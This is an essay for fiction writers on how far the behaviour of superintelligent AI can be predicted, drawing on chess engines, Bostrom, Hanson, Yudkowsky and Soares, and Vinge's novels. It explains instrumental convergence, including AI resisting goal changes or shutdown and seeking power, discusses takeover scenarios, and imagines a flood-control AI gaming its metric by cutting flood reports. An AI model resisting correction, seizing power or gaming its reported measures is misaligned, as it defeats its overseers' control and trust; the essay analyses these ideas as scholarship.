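Your forecasts of single moves therefore leave out your knowledge that Deep Blue chooses each move for where it leads. Knowing more chess would narrow the gap between RandomBlue and Deep Blue but not close it. Suppose you are good enough to put only 5% of your probability on serious blunders each turn. RandomBlue would then have about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of getting through 40 moves without one. Deep Blue would probably avoid them all, though you couldn't predict its moves. The gap would close only for a forecaster with unlimited computing power, who would know Deep Blue's move each turn and give it 100%, so that RandomBlue played exactly like Deep Blue.

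A surprising move also means something different depending on which program plays it. Suppose your opponent offers you its queen, apparently for nothing. Before it did, you judged this move 99% likely to be a blunder and 1% likely to win through some combination you couldn't see. Deep Blue will play the move if the move wins, and will play it perhaps once in 10,000 times if it is a blunder. The probability of seeing a winning queen offer is then 0.01, and the probability of seeing a blundered one is 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001. The odds are roughly 100 to 1 that you are about to lose. RandomBlue plays the move 1% of the time whether it is good or bad, so the move is still 99% likely to be a blunder after you see it, and you should take the queen.

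Writers who want a character to seem brilliant often make the character behave strangely. Strangeness alone only makes the character resemble RandomBlue, the hypothetical chess player that chooses its moves at random. A superhuman character's odd decisions have to turn out well more often than ordinary-looking decisions would have, and people in the story who understand what they are facing should start to worry when they see an odd decision.

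### Moves and results in numbers

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The formula takes no account of how anybody will move. Longer contests are even easier to predict: leaving draws aside, a player with a 400-point lead has about a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of ten games.

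Anyone who can read a rating list can pick the winner when one side leads by 800 points, but single moves are much harder to predict. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Maia-3 to predict which move a human of a given rating will play. It was right 57.1% of the time on about 884,000 positions from online blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested a smaller version of Maia-3 on blitz players rated above 3000 on the chess site Lichess, who are among the strongest humans there, and it predicted 60.1% of their moves. If each guess succeeded independently at that rate, the model would predict ten moves in a row about once in 160 attempts.

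Both studies measure how well programs predict people, so they are only a rough guide to how well people could predict a superhuman program. But Carlson's results show that many of a very strong player's moves can be predicted. Across blitz and slightly longer games, Maia-3 predicted 62.4% of moves by players rated 2500 to 2600 and 61.1% of moves by players rated above 3000. Many positions probably have an obvious reply, such as recapturing a piece, that both strong and very strong players find.

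The other moves are harder to predict. Carlson built a second model that adjusts Maia-3's guesses using evaluations from Stockfish, an engine much stronger than any human. This raised accuracy on the strongest blitz players from 60.1% to 66.1%. It helped most where Maia-3's top guess would have failed to a tactic and the human had avoided it. As Vinge's principle would suggest, Carlson needed an engine that calculates better than the players do to predict the moves that required calculation. An author can likewise expect to get much of a superhuman character's routine right but miss the decisions that determine the plot.

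Some of those decisions become easier to understand with study. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers found ideas in its games that were absent from human games and turned them into puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles, and all four then did better on positions that called for the same ideas. But the grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero's own play, and nobody writing before the transition has anything comparable to study.

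### When the prediction holds

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives an example of the same pattern outside chess. A friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You have no idea which way your friend will turn at each junction, but you are confident that you will arrive. You would be just as confident if the trip started from another part of the city.

Readers objected that this was nothing special. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, yet it still ends up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another said that nobody can tell when a thermostat set to 20°C will turn on the heating, yet the room's temperature is easy to predict. The thermostat is a fair comparison, but the pinball isn't, because the ball stops somewhere else if someone blocks the hole, whereas your friend takes another road to the same destination if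 someone closes the first. An author can check a prediction about a superintelligence in the same way, by putting an obstacle in its way and asking whether the result would still follow.

A forecaster can predict the result without predicting the moves only if four conditions hold: the forecaster knows the agent's goal, the agent has a large advantage in skill over whatever stands in its way, skill decides the outcome, and nobody equally skilled is working against the agent. A game between Stockfish and a human meets all four, but events outside chess often fail at least one.

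Luck sometimes matters more than skill. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains why with chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than past records for the same place. Since no measurement is perfect, more intelligence would not make it possible to predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next year. A superhuman character whose success depends entirely on the weather that afternoon is as likely to be unlucky as anyone else.

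But many goals don't require such a forecast. The thermostat has no information about next week's weather, but it keeps the room at 20°C by correcting each change as it happens. A good pinball player can't predict the ball's path either, but can keep it in play for a long time. Skill therefore matters more in a project that allows constant correction than in a single gamble, even when both depend on the same chaotic system.

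Knowing what the players want doesn't help predict the winner when they are equally strong. If two copies of Deep Blue play each other, each has an expected score of 0.5, even though both are trying to win. The same problem arises with evenly matched superintelligences that have incompatible goals. A forecaster can still predict how weaker parties will do. In a tournament between two equally strong chess engines and a human, either engine could win, but the human will almost certainly come last. A writer can therefore choose freely which superintelligence wins, but needs a special reason for humans to win, such as having a superintelligence on their side.

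### How large a handicap skill can overcome

A superhuman AI might begin with no money, body or legal rights in a world where humans own everything. Chess players have long tested how much skill can make up for this kind of disadvantage by having the stronger side start without one of its pieces, which they call giving odds. A knight is usually counted as worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. An extra knight normally decides a game between strong humans.

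Volunteers connected with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, have built versions of it that specialise in playing at odds. In a 2024 match, one of them played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, starting each without a knight. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14–2 at knight odds. He then played at rook odds, expecting the bigger handicap to make more of a difference, but lost again, by 9.5 to 4.5, as Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In a public challenge in March 2026, Leela started without its queen, and its opponents started without a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games against it at the slower of the blitz time limits, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong beat it overall, by 20 to 14,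 according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

These games were fast, and Leela did less well in slower ones. On 29 November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played Leela at rook odds, with 90 minutes each and 30 extra seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans' average rating was 2166, well below grandmaster level, and Leela played about as well as a human rated 2321 would without the handicap. In blitz at the same odds, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its equivalent rating was 2909. The extra time was therefore worth about 600 rating points to the humans. The humans who won had to play almost perfectly. All of them had at least 97% accuracy by Lichess's measure, while some players lost with more than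 90%.

This gives authors a reason to decide how fast the transition goes before deciding who wins. If it takes decades, the humans are in something like the games in Jerusalem, with time to notice a trap and trade down to a simple position. A transition of a few weeks is more like blitz, and the humans may lose even with an enormous lead in resources.

It is uncertain how far the comparison with chess extends. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that a sufficiently capable AI might conquer the stock market in a month starting with $1,000, or defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Nobody has tested claims like these. In chess, both sides know all the rules and can see all the pieces, and the human can't switch off the opponent. The real world has rules that nobody has discovered yet, which gives a superior mind more room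 for moves that humans would never consider. But some experiments take months and some factories take years to build, however clever the planner. The odds games show that a lead in material can be worth much less than it looks, but not how much more intelligent than humans an AI would need to be to defeat an army.

The stronger side doesn't have to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence*, a post about the engine's blind spots, gives positions in which Stockfish's evaluation counts a material advantage that leads only to a draw. Stockfish still beats every human. A writer can therefore give a superhuman character some conspicuous failings without making its success implausible.

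### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, build their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a similar distinction between **easy calls** and **hard calls** about the future. A competent forecaster knows which are which. Quirk quotes two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can predict which lottery numbers will come up, but it is an easy call that your ticket won't win. An ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. Similarly, it is often easy to predict that people will eventually build something that physics allows, but hard to predict when.

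Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but hard to predict how. They also think it is easy to predict that everyone will die if anyone builds one with anything like present methods. Their book includes a story of how this might happen, which the online supplement *Resources for Part II* says is not a prediction. They admit that even easy predictions can fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke apart in the air in 1972.

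Their examples are easy to predict for different reasons. The ice cube melts because almost every way the molecules could move leads to melted ice. Most legal sequences of chess moves would not win, but Stockfish wins because it selects the ones that do. Making it move at random would turn it into a hopeless player, whereas stirring the glass at random wouldn't keep the ice from melting. The prediction that a superintelligence *could* defeat humanity is like the one about Stockfish because it depends on skill. The prediction that it *would* depends on what it wants, and Yudkowsky and Soares reason about that more as they do about the ice cube.

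### "It will achieve its goal"

We know Deep Blue's goal because its programmers built it to win at chess, and we know your friend's goal because they agreed to drive you to the airport. If we don't know the goal, "it will achieve its goal" doesn't exclude any outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point in a passage quoted in *Book Review*, a long review of their book. A car that ends up at the supermarket has succeeded if the driver wanted groceries and failed if the driver was trying to reach a hospital. A forecaster who sees where the car stopped and then calls that place the goal can never be wrong, but hasn't predicted anything. The review also quotes the book's view that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", so we seem to lack the knowledge of the goal that made the chess result easy to predict.

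One reply is that people can infer a goal from an agent's record. Arbital suggests that if a short description covers the results of everything an agent has done so far, people can treat it as the agent's goal and expect more results of the same kind. That is reasonable as long as the agent's options stay roughly the same. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that new options can reveal preferences that nobody suspected. Evolution shaped humans to seek energy-rich food, and no observer of early humans would have guessed that their descendants would choose ice cream. An AI's record from before the transition has the same weakness, because it shows only what the AI chose from the options it had then.

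Another reply is that some predictions don't require knowing the goal. An explorer who found a well-designed alien machine could guess that its cables carry power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means. The thesis supports predictions about which resources a superintelligence will collect, but is less useful for predicting what it will finally do with them.

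Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on a third reply, that almost any goal would lead to the same end. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, also part of the book's online supplement, they argue that every story in which all goes well needs the future to follow one narrow path, because humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem. If they are right, a writer can predict the result without knowing which goal the AI will have. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also denies that the matter is settled.

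The argument is weakest where it counts possible goals. Physicists can calculate how likely the different arrangements of molecules in an ice cube are. Nobody has a comparable theory for goals, and "most possible goals" depends on how one lists them, as the chance of survival did with Porter's coin. A superintelligence's goals would also come from a training process that its developers design and try to steer. Most possible sequences of chess moves fail to win, but Stockfish can still win because it doesn't choose its moves at random. So the argument depends on how well developers can steer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers steer badly, because they grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers and don't understand what results. Evidence about training could support or undermine that claim, but it is harder to judge than whether an ice cube will melt.

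Writers can avoid the dispute by choosing the AI's goal themselves, which makes the prediction conditional on that goal. Suppose a story puts an AI in charge of a coastal city's flood defences and stipulates that it wants to keep the streets dry. It is far better at this than any engineer, and no rival is trying to flood the city. The weather is chaotic, but the AI can adjust the gates and pumps as the rain falls, so its skill determines whether the streets flood, unless a storm brings more water than the pumps can carry. The writer can then say that the streets stay dry in ordinary storms without knowing how the AI does it.

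One cloudless morning, the AI floods the central park. The mayor would have given that a 1% chance beforehand, but should now conclude that a storm is coming or that the park was the right place for the water. The author still has to invent the reason, and Vinge's law limits how good that reason can be. The city had been measuring the AI's success by the number of flooding reports. If the AI's goal turns out to be fewer reports, the same reasoning predicts that the reports will stop, whether or not the streets still flood.

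## Reasoning from physical limits, competition and goals

The flood-control AI was predictable because its author had chosen its goal. Writers can make some predictions about the world after the transition without choosing a goal, because those predictions would hold whoever ended up in charge. Nobody can send a signal faster than light, whatever copies itself fastest tends to become common, and nearly every project needs energy and materials. A writer can work out a good deal of a setting from facts like these before inventing anything.

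### Light and energy

In his 1998 commentary on Vinge, Bostrom thought people could predict with reasonable confidence that a superintelligence would start a spherical wave of colonisation, spreading into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives his reasons at more length. They depend on von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair themselves and build copies of themselves from whatever they find. A civilisation would need to build only one successful probe, and its descendants would continue the colonisation.

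Because expansion takes so few resources, it is worthwhile even for an agent with little use for distant stars. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could turn faraway matter into defences for the planet or into computers that plan how to use it better. One that wanted only 32 paperclips might keep collecting resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as nothing else served its goal better. The wave would stop once the accelerating expansion of the universe had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

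Writers can use known physics to work out some of a story's numbers. Accelerating one kilogram to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10^16 joules, roughly what humanity now uses in twelve minutes. Settlers expanding at that speed would be 500 light-years from Earth after a thousand years, and their news would take another 500 years to get home. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a story set then can't have an empire that spans the galaxy.

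Fast minds would notice light-speed delays over much shorter distances. The prisoner in Vinge's 1993 essay thinks a million times faster than its keepers. A radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, which the prisoner would experience as a month. Such a mind would have to stay small or let its distant parts act on their own. The same reasoning supports Vinge's suggestion, in his 1998 replies, that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move at higher rates.

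Bostrom noticed that his prediction conflicted with Vinge's explanation of why the universe looks empty. This puzzle, known as Fermi's paradox, is that intelligent life should have arisen elsewhere, yet nobody has seen any. In Kelly's 1995 *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary*, Vinge described one theory that civilisations exterminate themselves and another that they become "so weird there's no way to interact with them". He leaned towards the second because he could see humans becoming weird before his eyes. In a later interview with io9, he said the paradox was in some ways "the space-like analog of the Singularity".

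If Bostrom is right, weirdness alone can't explain the Fermi paradox. People would notice a civilisation taking stars apart, however strange its thoughts. At half the speed of light, a wave of expansion would cross the galaxy in about 200,000 years. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so a wave that started in it long ago would already have reached us. Weirdness would also have to stop every civilisation, and every faction within each one, from expanding, since a single group could start a wave. Vinge suggested that people might mistake a superintelligence for a force of nature, but he conceded in 1998 that self-destruction would explain the paradox better than the singularity does.

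An empty sky counts against Bostrom's prediction only if other civilisations built a superintelligence, and nobody knows whether any did. Physics limits how fast a wave of expansion can travel, but it can't show that anyone will launch one or what they will build in the regions it reaches. Vinge's warning about barriers that turn out to be misconceptions applies here too, and Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might exploit undiscovered physical phenomena.

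### What competition selects

In 1998, Hal Finney granted that people may be like ants to post-singularity minds, but pointed out that ants can predict some human behaviour. He thought Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might give humans similar knowledge of those minds.

Forecasters can reason from selection without understanding any individual mind. Suppose that 1% of a population of digital minds devote themselves to making copies and double in number every year, while the number of other minds stays constant. After ten years the copiers have multiplied about a thousandfold and make up 91% of the population. A forecaster can therefore predict that most minds will be keen copiers, provided that copies resemble their originals, there is room for them, and nobody can stop them. Bostrom agreed that competition between independent agents would make some of their behaviour predictable,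 though he suspected that there might be only one agent.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) applies this kind of reasoning to a whole society. His one assumption about technology is that engineers learn to scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. He calls the result an em, short for emulation, and uses standard economics and other social science to work out how ems would live. He published an article-length version of the argument, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum in 2008.

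In the article, the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars and the millionth copy a few thousand or less. Employers would therefore train a few emulations intensively and copy the best. Wages would fall too low for most humans to live on if machines could do every job, but wages for waiters and entertainers could rise if rich people still wanted humans in those jobs. Either way, most income would go to the owners of land and machines, and even a small share of that wealth could keep a human in comfort. Some emulations might have bodies a few millimetres tall. Billions of them could then live in the space of one skyscraper, at rents too high for most humans. Hanson argued that these conclusions hold whether the law treats emulations as slaves, debtors or free workers.

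One assumption can supply so much of the setting because the inhabitants are copies of people. Bostrom calls this predictability through inheritance, and warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt an emulation's inherited motives. The more its owners edit an emulation, the less they can learn about it from studying human workers. Hanson quoted Vinge as saying that the article avoided "much of the distracting weirdness" but that some appeared in its later part.

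The assumption is open to doubt. The economist Arnold Kling (2008) argued that nobody could build a brain emulator, because a brain depends on its body's experiences. He said an emulator that hadn't lived in his body while he learned to catch a baseball couldn't make that body catch one. A reader replied that an accurate copy of his brain would include what he had learned. Timing is a bigger problem for Hanson. He guessed in 2008 that copying the brain was the best route to advanced machine intelligence within a century, but the AI systems that companies have built since then aren't copies of anyone's brain. His book can still be read as a claim about what would follow if emulations came first, but a writer who borrows its world has to explain why they did.

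### Hanson's growth estimate

In the 2008 article, Hanson also divides economic history into eras of steady growth, separated by rare transitions to a faster rate. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry cut the world economy's doubling time to about 15 years. These were speed-ups of roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. If another transition followed the same pattern, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon double "in somewhere from a week to a month".

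His figures don't give that answer. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks.

The mismatch probably comes from an older paper, Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). It fitted two models to estimates of world output over two million years. In the model Hanson preferred, a transition can be sudden or gradual. The one from hunting to farming was sudden, but the one from farming to industry was so gradual that the world was still partway through it around 2000. In this model, output doubles every 6.3 years once the transition to industry is complete, and the familiar 15 years is the doubling time partway through. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 gives 38 days, and dividing it by 250 gives 9 days, which is close to "a week to a month", though Hanson doesn't say he calculated it this way.

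If he did, he combined inconsistent figures, because the 60-fold speed-up comes from dividing 900 by 15. With a doubling time of 6.3 years, industry is about 144 times as fast as farming. Using the preferred model throughout gives a shorter and narrower range.

| Current doubling time | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years, as in the 2008 article | 60 to 250 | 3 months to 3 weeks |
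| 6.3 years, with the article's speed-ups | 60 to 250 | 38 to 9 days |
| 6.3 years, preferred model throughout | 144 to 246 | 16 to 9 days |
| 15 years, the paper's other model | about 4 to 270 | 4 years to 3 weeks |

The answer therefore ranges from nine days to four years, depending on how one fits a curve to past data. In a June 1998 mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson had given a range of one month to four years.

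Hanson also tested both models by fitting them to data from before 1900 and using them to predict economic growth in the twentieth century. The economy actually grew 37-fold. The model he liked less predicted 35-fold growth. The one he preferred predicted 22-fold, mainly because it dated the transition to industry about 40 years too late, though its estimate of industry's doubling time was almost exactly right. No test of this kind can make up for having only three or four transitions to learn from, and in the abstract of the final version Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

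A pattern also doesn't explain how an economy could double so fast. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that such fast growth would require a technology that improves almost every kind of investment at once, because whatever it didn't improve would become a bottleneck. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. He doubted then that any single technology could cause such growth. By 2008 he thought that machines able to replace human workers might, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries and factories can make machines much faster than parents can raise children. A writer who wants fast growth can look for whatever would still be slow, such as pouring concrete, growing crops or getting a permit.

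Physics limits how long such growth could last. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as humanity uses, so our energy use could double about 44 times before matching the Sun's output. If energy use grew in step with the economy, that would take 660 years at today's growth rate, less than four years if the economy doubled every month, and less than two if it doubled every two weeks. Growth could last longer if people used energy more cleverly, but Hanson also expected a faster era to reach fundamental limits within a few decades.

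Spreading into space wouldn't sustain explosive economic growth for long. The volume inside a frontier that moves at constant speed grows with the cube of time, so it doubles only three times between years 1,000 and 2,000 of an expansion. A story set a month after the transition might take place during explosive growth, but one set a thousand years later would almost certainly take place after that growth has ended.

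### Means that serve almost any goal

Writers can predict little from competition once a single superintelligence has defeated all its rivals. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what such an agent would do. If its designers succeed, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If it began as a copy of a human, it may keep human motives. And according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, the same means help with very different ends, so people may be able to predict some of the means it will use even without knowing its final goal.

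The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the original case. According to the abstract on his page *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), a goal-seeking system will try to improve itself, protect its goals from modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In a talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would converge on the same architecture. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom found the word misleading, noting that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns even though doing so helps them with most of their goals.

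Bostrom's own version has five such means, and he gives exceptions to each.

| Means | Why it usually helps | When an agent might do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its goal. | A copy with the same goal can take over. |
| Keeping the same final goals | A later self with other goals would abandon the present ones. | Others will make a deal only if it changes its goals. |
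| Greater intelligence | It makes better decisions. | It has a reliable adviser, or thinking costs too much. |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same inputs. | Rebels could use the technology against it. |
| More resources | It can build, compute and defend more. | Rivals already hold everything within reach. |

The exceptions are useful to writers because they give an AI reasons to behave unexpectedly. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain. He also stresses that we can predict the pursuit of these means but not the particular actions, so Vingean uncertainty remains.

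The main recent criticism comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many agents will therefore pursue it.
3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together.

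An AI might not share Thorstad's scruples, but he answers that the known examples of badly mistaken goals mostly involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing program that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the moral objection. It is weaker evidence of what an AI would do if it had the power to act, because a system can recognise what people think is wrong without having the goal of avoiding it.

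Researchers have also tried to prove that agents will seek power. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified case of the theorem, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room from which it can reach any of three others. If four different values are assigned to the outcomes at random, the best outcome can be reached from the room three times out of four, so under most assignments the agent does better by staying switched on.

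Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have if someone shuffled them. He also applies the method to a case where shutdown is replaced with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave, which has nine harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. When the values are shuffled, the best of the twelve outcomes is in Dreamland nine times out of twelve, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents will choose to go there forever. If that seems absurd because the ways of counting sheep are much alike, then the number of outcomes was already a poor guide to what an agent will choose.

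The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the thesis in response to earlier sceptical papers by Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow. It models agents whose goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, taking it can't leave the agent worse off, whatever its goal. But often neither option includes everything the other offers. An AI choosing between a shipyard and a seed bank would gain different abilities from each, and nobody can say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, except about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent has an option that would let it bring about almost any outcome, so its goal hardly affects whether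 it takes that option.

Writers can use the thesis in the same way. An AI in a position to take over the world will probably want to, whatever its final goal, unless its goals include something like Thorstad's scruples. An AI that runs a hospital and is choosing between two ordinary budgets could pick either, so the writer has to decide what it cares about.

### Where the winning values lead

In 1998, Bostrom proposed a way to predict the goals of superintelligences as well as their means. He reasoned that people will build the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what those minds value. Advanced technology will then let the minds reshape the world to suit their values. He concluded that it might be enough, for predicting the long-run future, to work out what the most influential people will value when the first superintelligence appears.

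He called this the **track hypothesis**. Each plausible value has a corresponding end state, the one that contains as much of that value as possible. Once events start down the track to an end state, they continue until they reach it, and matter throughout the colonised region ends up in whatever arrangement serves the value best. If only a few values are plausible, there are only a few possible futures to consider.

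The hypothesis requires the designers to give the AI their values, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could produce unintended ones. It also requires the AI to keep those values. He thought it would, since nothing about intelligence makes a mind abandon its goals for worthier ones. Distance makes keeping them harder, because outposts 500 light-years apart can't consult each other and every copy has to keep to the goal on its own. The hypothesis also requires somebody to win. If many agents go on competing, each has to use its resources on whatever keeps it in the competition, and the world may end up in a state that none of them values.

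Writers therefore have to choose which constraint to rely on. Hanson's kind of economics is a better guide to daily life than anyone's ideals in a world with many rivals of similar strength. But if one ruler is unchallenged, that ruler's values matter most, and market wages may not exist at all.

Bostrom cautioned that even someone who knew which value would win might be unable to calculate which physical structure would maximise it. He asked what a universe containing as much pleasure as possible would look like, and nobody can answer that. His deliberately silly example is a superintelligence that wants as many park benches as possible. Even there, the best design is the smallest object that still counts as a bench, so the look of the universe depends on how the AI defines one. A writer who knew the structure would still not know what it was like to live there.

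### From constraints to a setting

Suppose a writer sets a story on Earth forty years after a superintelligence sent out its first probes at half the speed of light. The superintelligence has no rivals, and its makers wanted to save the world's dying languages. The frontier is now 20 light-years away. For each light-year of distance, a probe takes two years to travel out and its report takes one year to come back, so Earth has heard only from stars within about 13 light-years. No character on Earth can know what is happening at the frontier now.

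The AI has nearly absolute power, so the writer can also assume that it guards its archives, keeps backups far from Earth, gathers more energy than any archive seems to need and resists anyone who tries to change its goal. With no competitors, it doesn't have to pay wages or make a profit. If the writer wants a labour market, the AI must have a reason to allow one.

Beyond that point, the constraints don't determine what happens. A language might count as saved once the AI has recorded every word of it, and then the AI no longer needs the speakers. Or it might count as saved only while children grow up speaking it, and then the AI could cover the Earth with well-fed villages that nobody may leave. Both worlds are consistent with the same physics and the same stated goal, so the writer has to choose one and then work out details such as what the AI does when a child in one of the villages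 makes up a new word.

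## Where fiction writers set the story

A writer can work out a world from physics and a stated goal, but a story also needs a character the reader can follow. No author can write the thoughts of a mind much better than their own, so novelists have mostly handled the problem by choosing where to place characters with human-level minds. Each placement makes one part of the future easy to describe but leaves out another.

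### Vinge's list

In *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge concluded from Campbell's letter that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that writers could also show the superman when senile, an option Campbell had never mentioned to him.

Vinge kept superhuman minds offstage in *The Peace War* (1984), in which an organisation that rules the world has suppressed most advanced technology. He told Mike Godwin, in Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, that the singularity is in the book, "but far offstage". Frank Herbert's *Dune* does the same with an ancient ban on thinking machines. A disaster like the nuclear war in Vinge's *Omni* column also works because, as he told Blaschke, it leaves a mixture of old and new technology that an author can describe. Such books can be about almost anything except superhuman minds, but the author has to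 explain what stopped progress.

Vinge's example of the second method is Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, about brilliant children who hide their gifts. A child who will grow up to outthink the author may not be able to yet, but the book has to end before the child grows up. His example of disguise is Campbell's own story "The Idealists". A superhuman mind pretending to be ordinary talks like an ordinary person, which any competent novelist can write, but the reader then sees mostly the pretence. His example of a senile superman comes from an episode of *Quark*, an American television comedy. The character has lost to age the thoughts that the writers couldn't have supplied, but also most of what made the character superhuman.

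A related method is to follow people who are not changed themselves. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* cites Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, where some characters are immune to the biological transformation that overtakes everyone else. These characters can describe it from outside but cannot explain its purpose.

### Stopping at the edge

In 1987, Vinge thought the best a writer could do was creep up on the singularity and "hang ten at its edge", like a surfer with all ten toes over the front of the board. He came closest to it in *Rainbows End* (2006), which is set in 2025. Its hero, Robert Gu, is a poet who has recovered from Alzheimer's disease thanks to a new treatment. He has to go back to school in a world where people wear their computers, see illusions through contact lenses and often meet as projected images.

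When a cartoon rabbit named Rabbit starts making deals in this world, hardly anyone wonders whether a human is behind it. James Pulizzi, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reads Rabbit as an AI that has emerged from the network. A few intelligence agents in the novel suspect this but can't prove it. Vinge can therefore include a possibly superhuman character while leaving open whether the transition has begun.

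Rabbit can't be too clever, because teenagers, pensioners and soldiers have to defeat it. The novel also ends before the events that made its setting interesting, and the setting is so close to the present that readers can soon compare it with what actually happened.

### Skipping over it

Vinge sets *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) after the transition. His characters travel forward in time in bobbles, spheres inside which time stops. Those who come out after a certain date in the 23rd century find ruined cities and no people. Two of them, Yelén and Marta Korolev, spend 50 million years gathering the other survivors, about 300 people, and moving them forward together. Then someone tampers with the computers so that Marta stays outside during a jump. She dies after forty years alone, and Yelén asks Wil Brierson, a policeman from an earlier century, to find out who did it.

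Vinge tells the reader a lot about the years just before the disappearance. Characters who left even slightly later have much better equipment. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) describes two groups of enhanced humans from the early 23rd century. The first group could extract antimatter from the Sun and build a time machine. The second, two years later and slightly more intelligent, found such projects boring. The boredom is the cleverer detail because it shows minds beginning to want different things without Vinge having to invent what they wanted.

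He also describes what the event left behind. Della Lu, another survivor, has spent most of 9,000 years exploring the galaxy alone. She found two other civilisations that had vanished in a similar way, but no proof of the cause. None of the survivors saw the event, because they were all inside bobbles when it happened, and Vinge never shows it or says where anyone went.

The characters fill the gap with theories, including alien invasion, ecological crisis and nuclear war, according to *Singularities* (Raulerson, 2013), a scholarly book on this fiction. One character argues instead that humanity moved on. In this account, almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially for two thousand years, and by 2200 people could increase intelligence itself. Fifty years after they could achieve any goal they could state, "there would still be goals and there would still be striving", but of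 a kind that the survivors couldn't understand. The mild claim allows the character to predict that goals and striving would remain without describing them.

These theories matter to the plot because the Korolevs want to rebuild civilisation and reach a singularity of their own. The plan is hopeful if the missing billions went somewhere better, but reckless if aliens killed them for getting that far. So the reader has a reason to care which theory is right, though Vinge never has to describe the answer. Meanwhile, the murder gives the reader a mystery that can be solved, because the killer has human motives that Brierson can work out.

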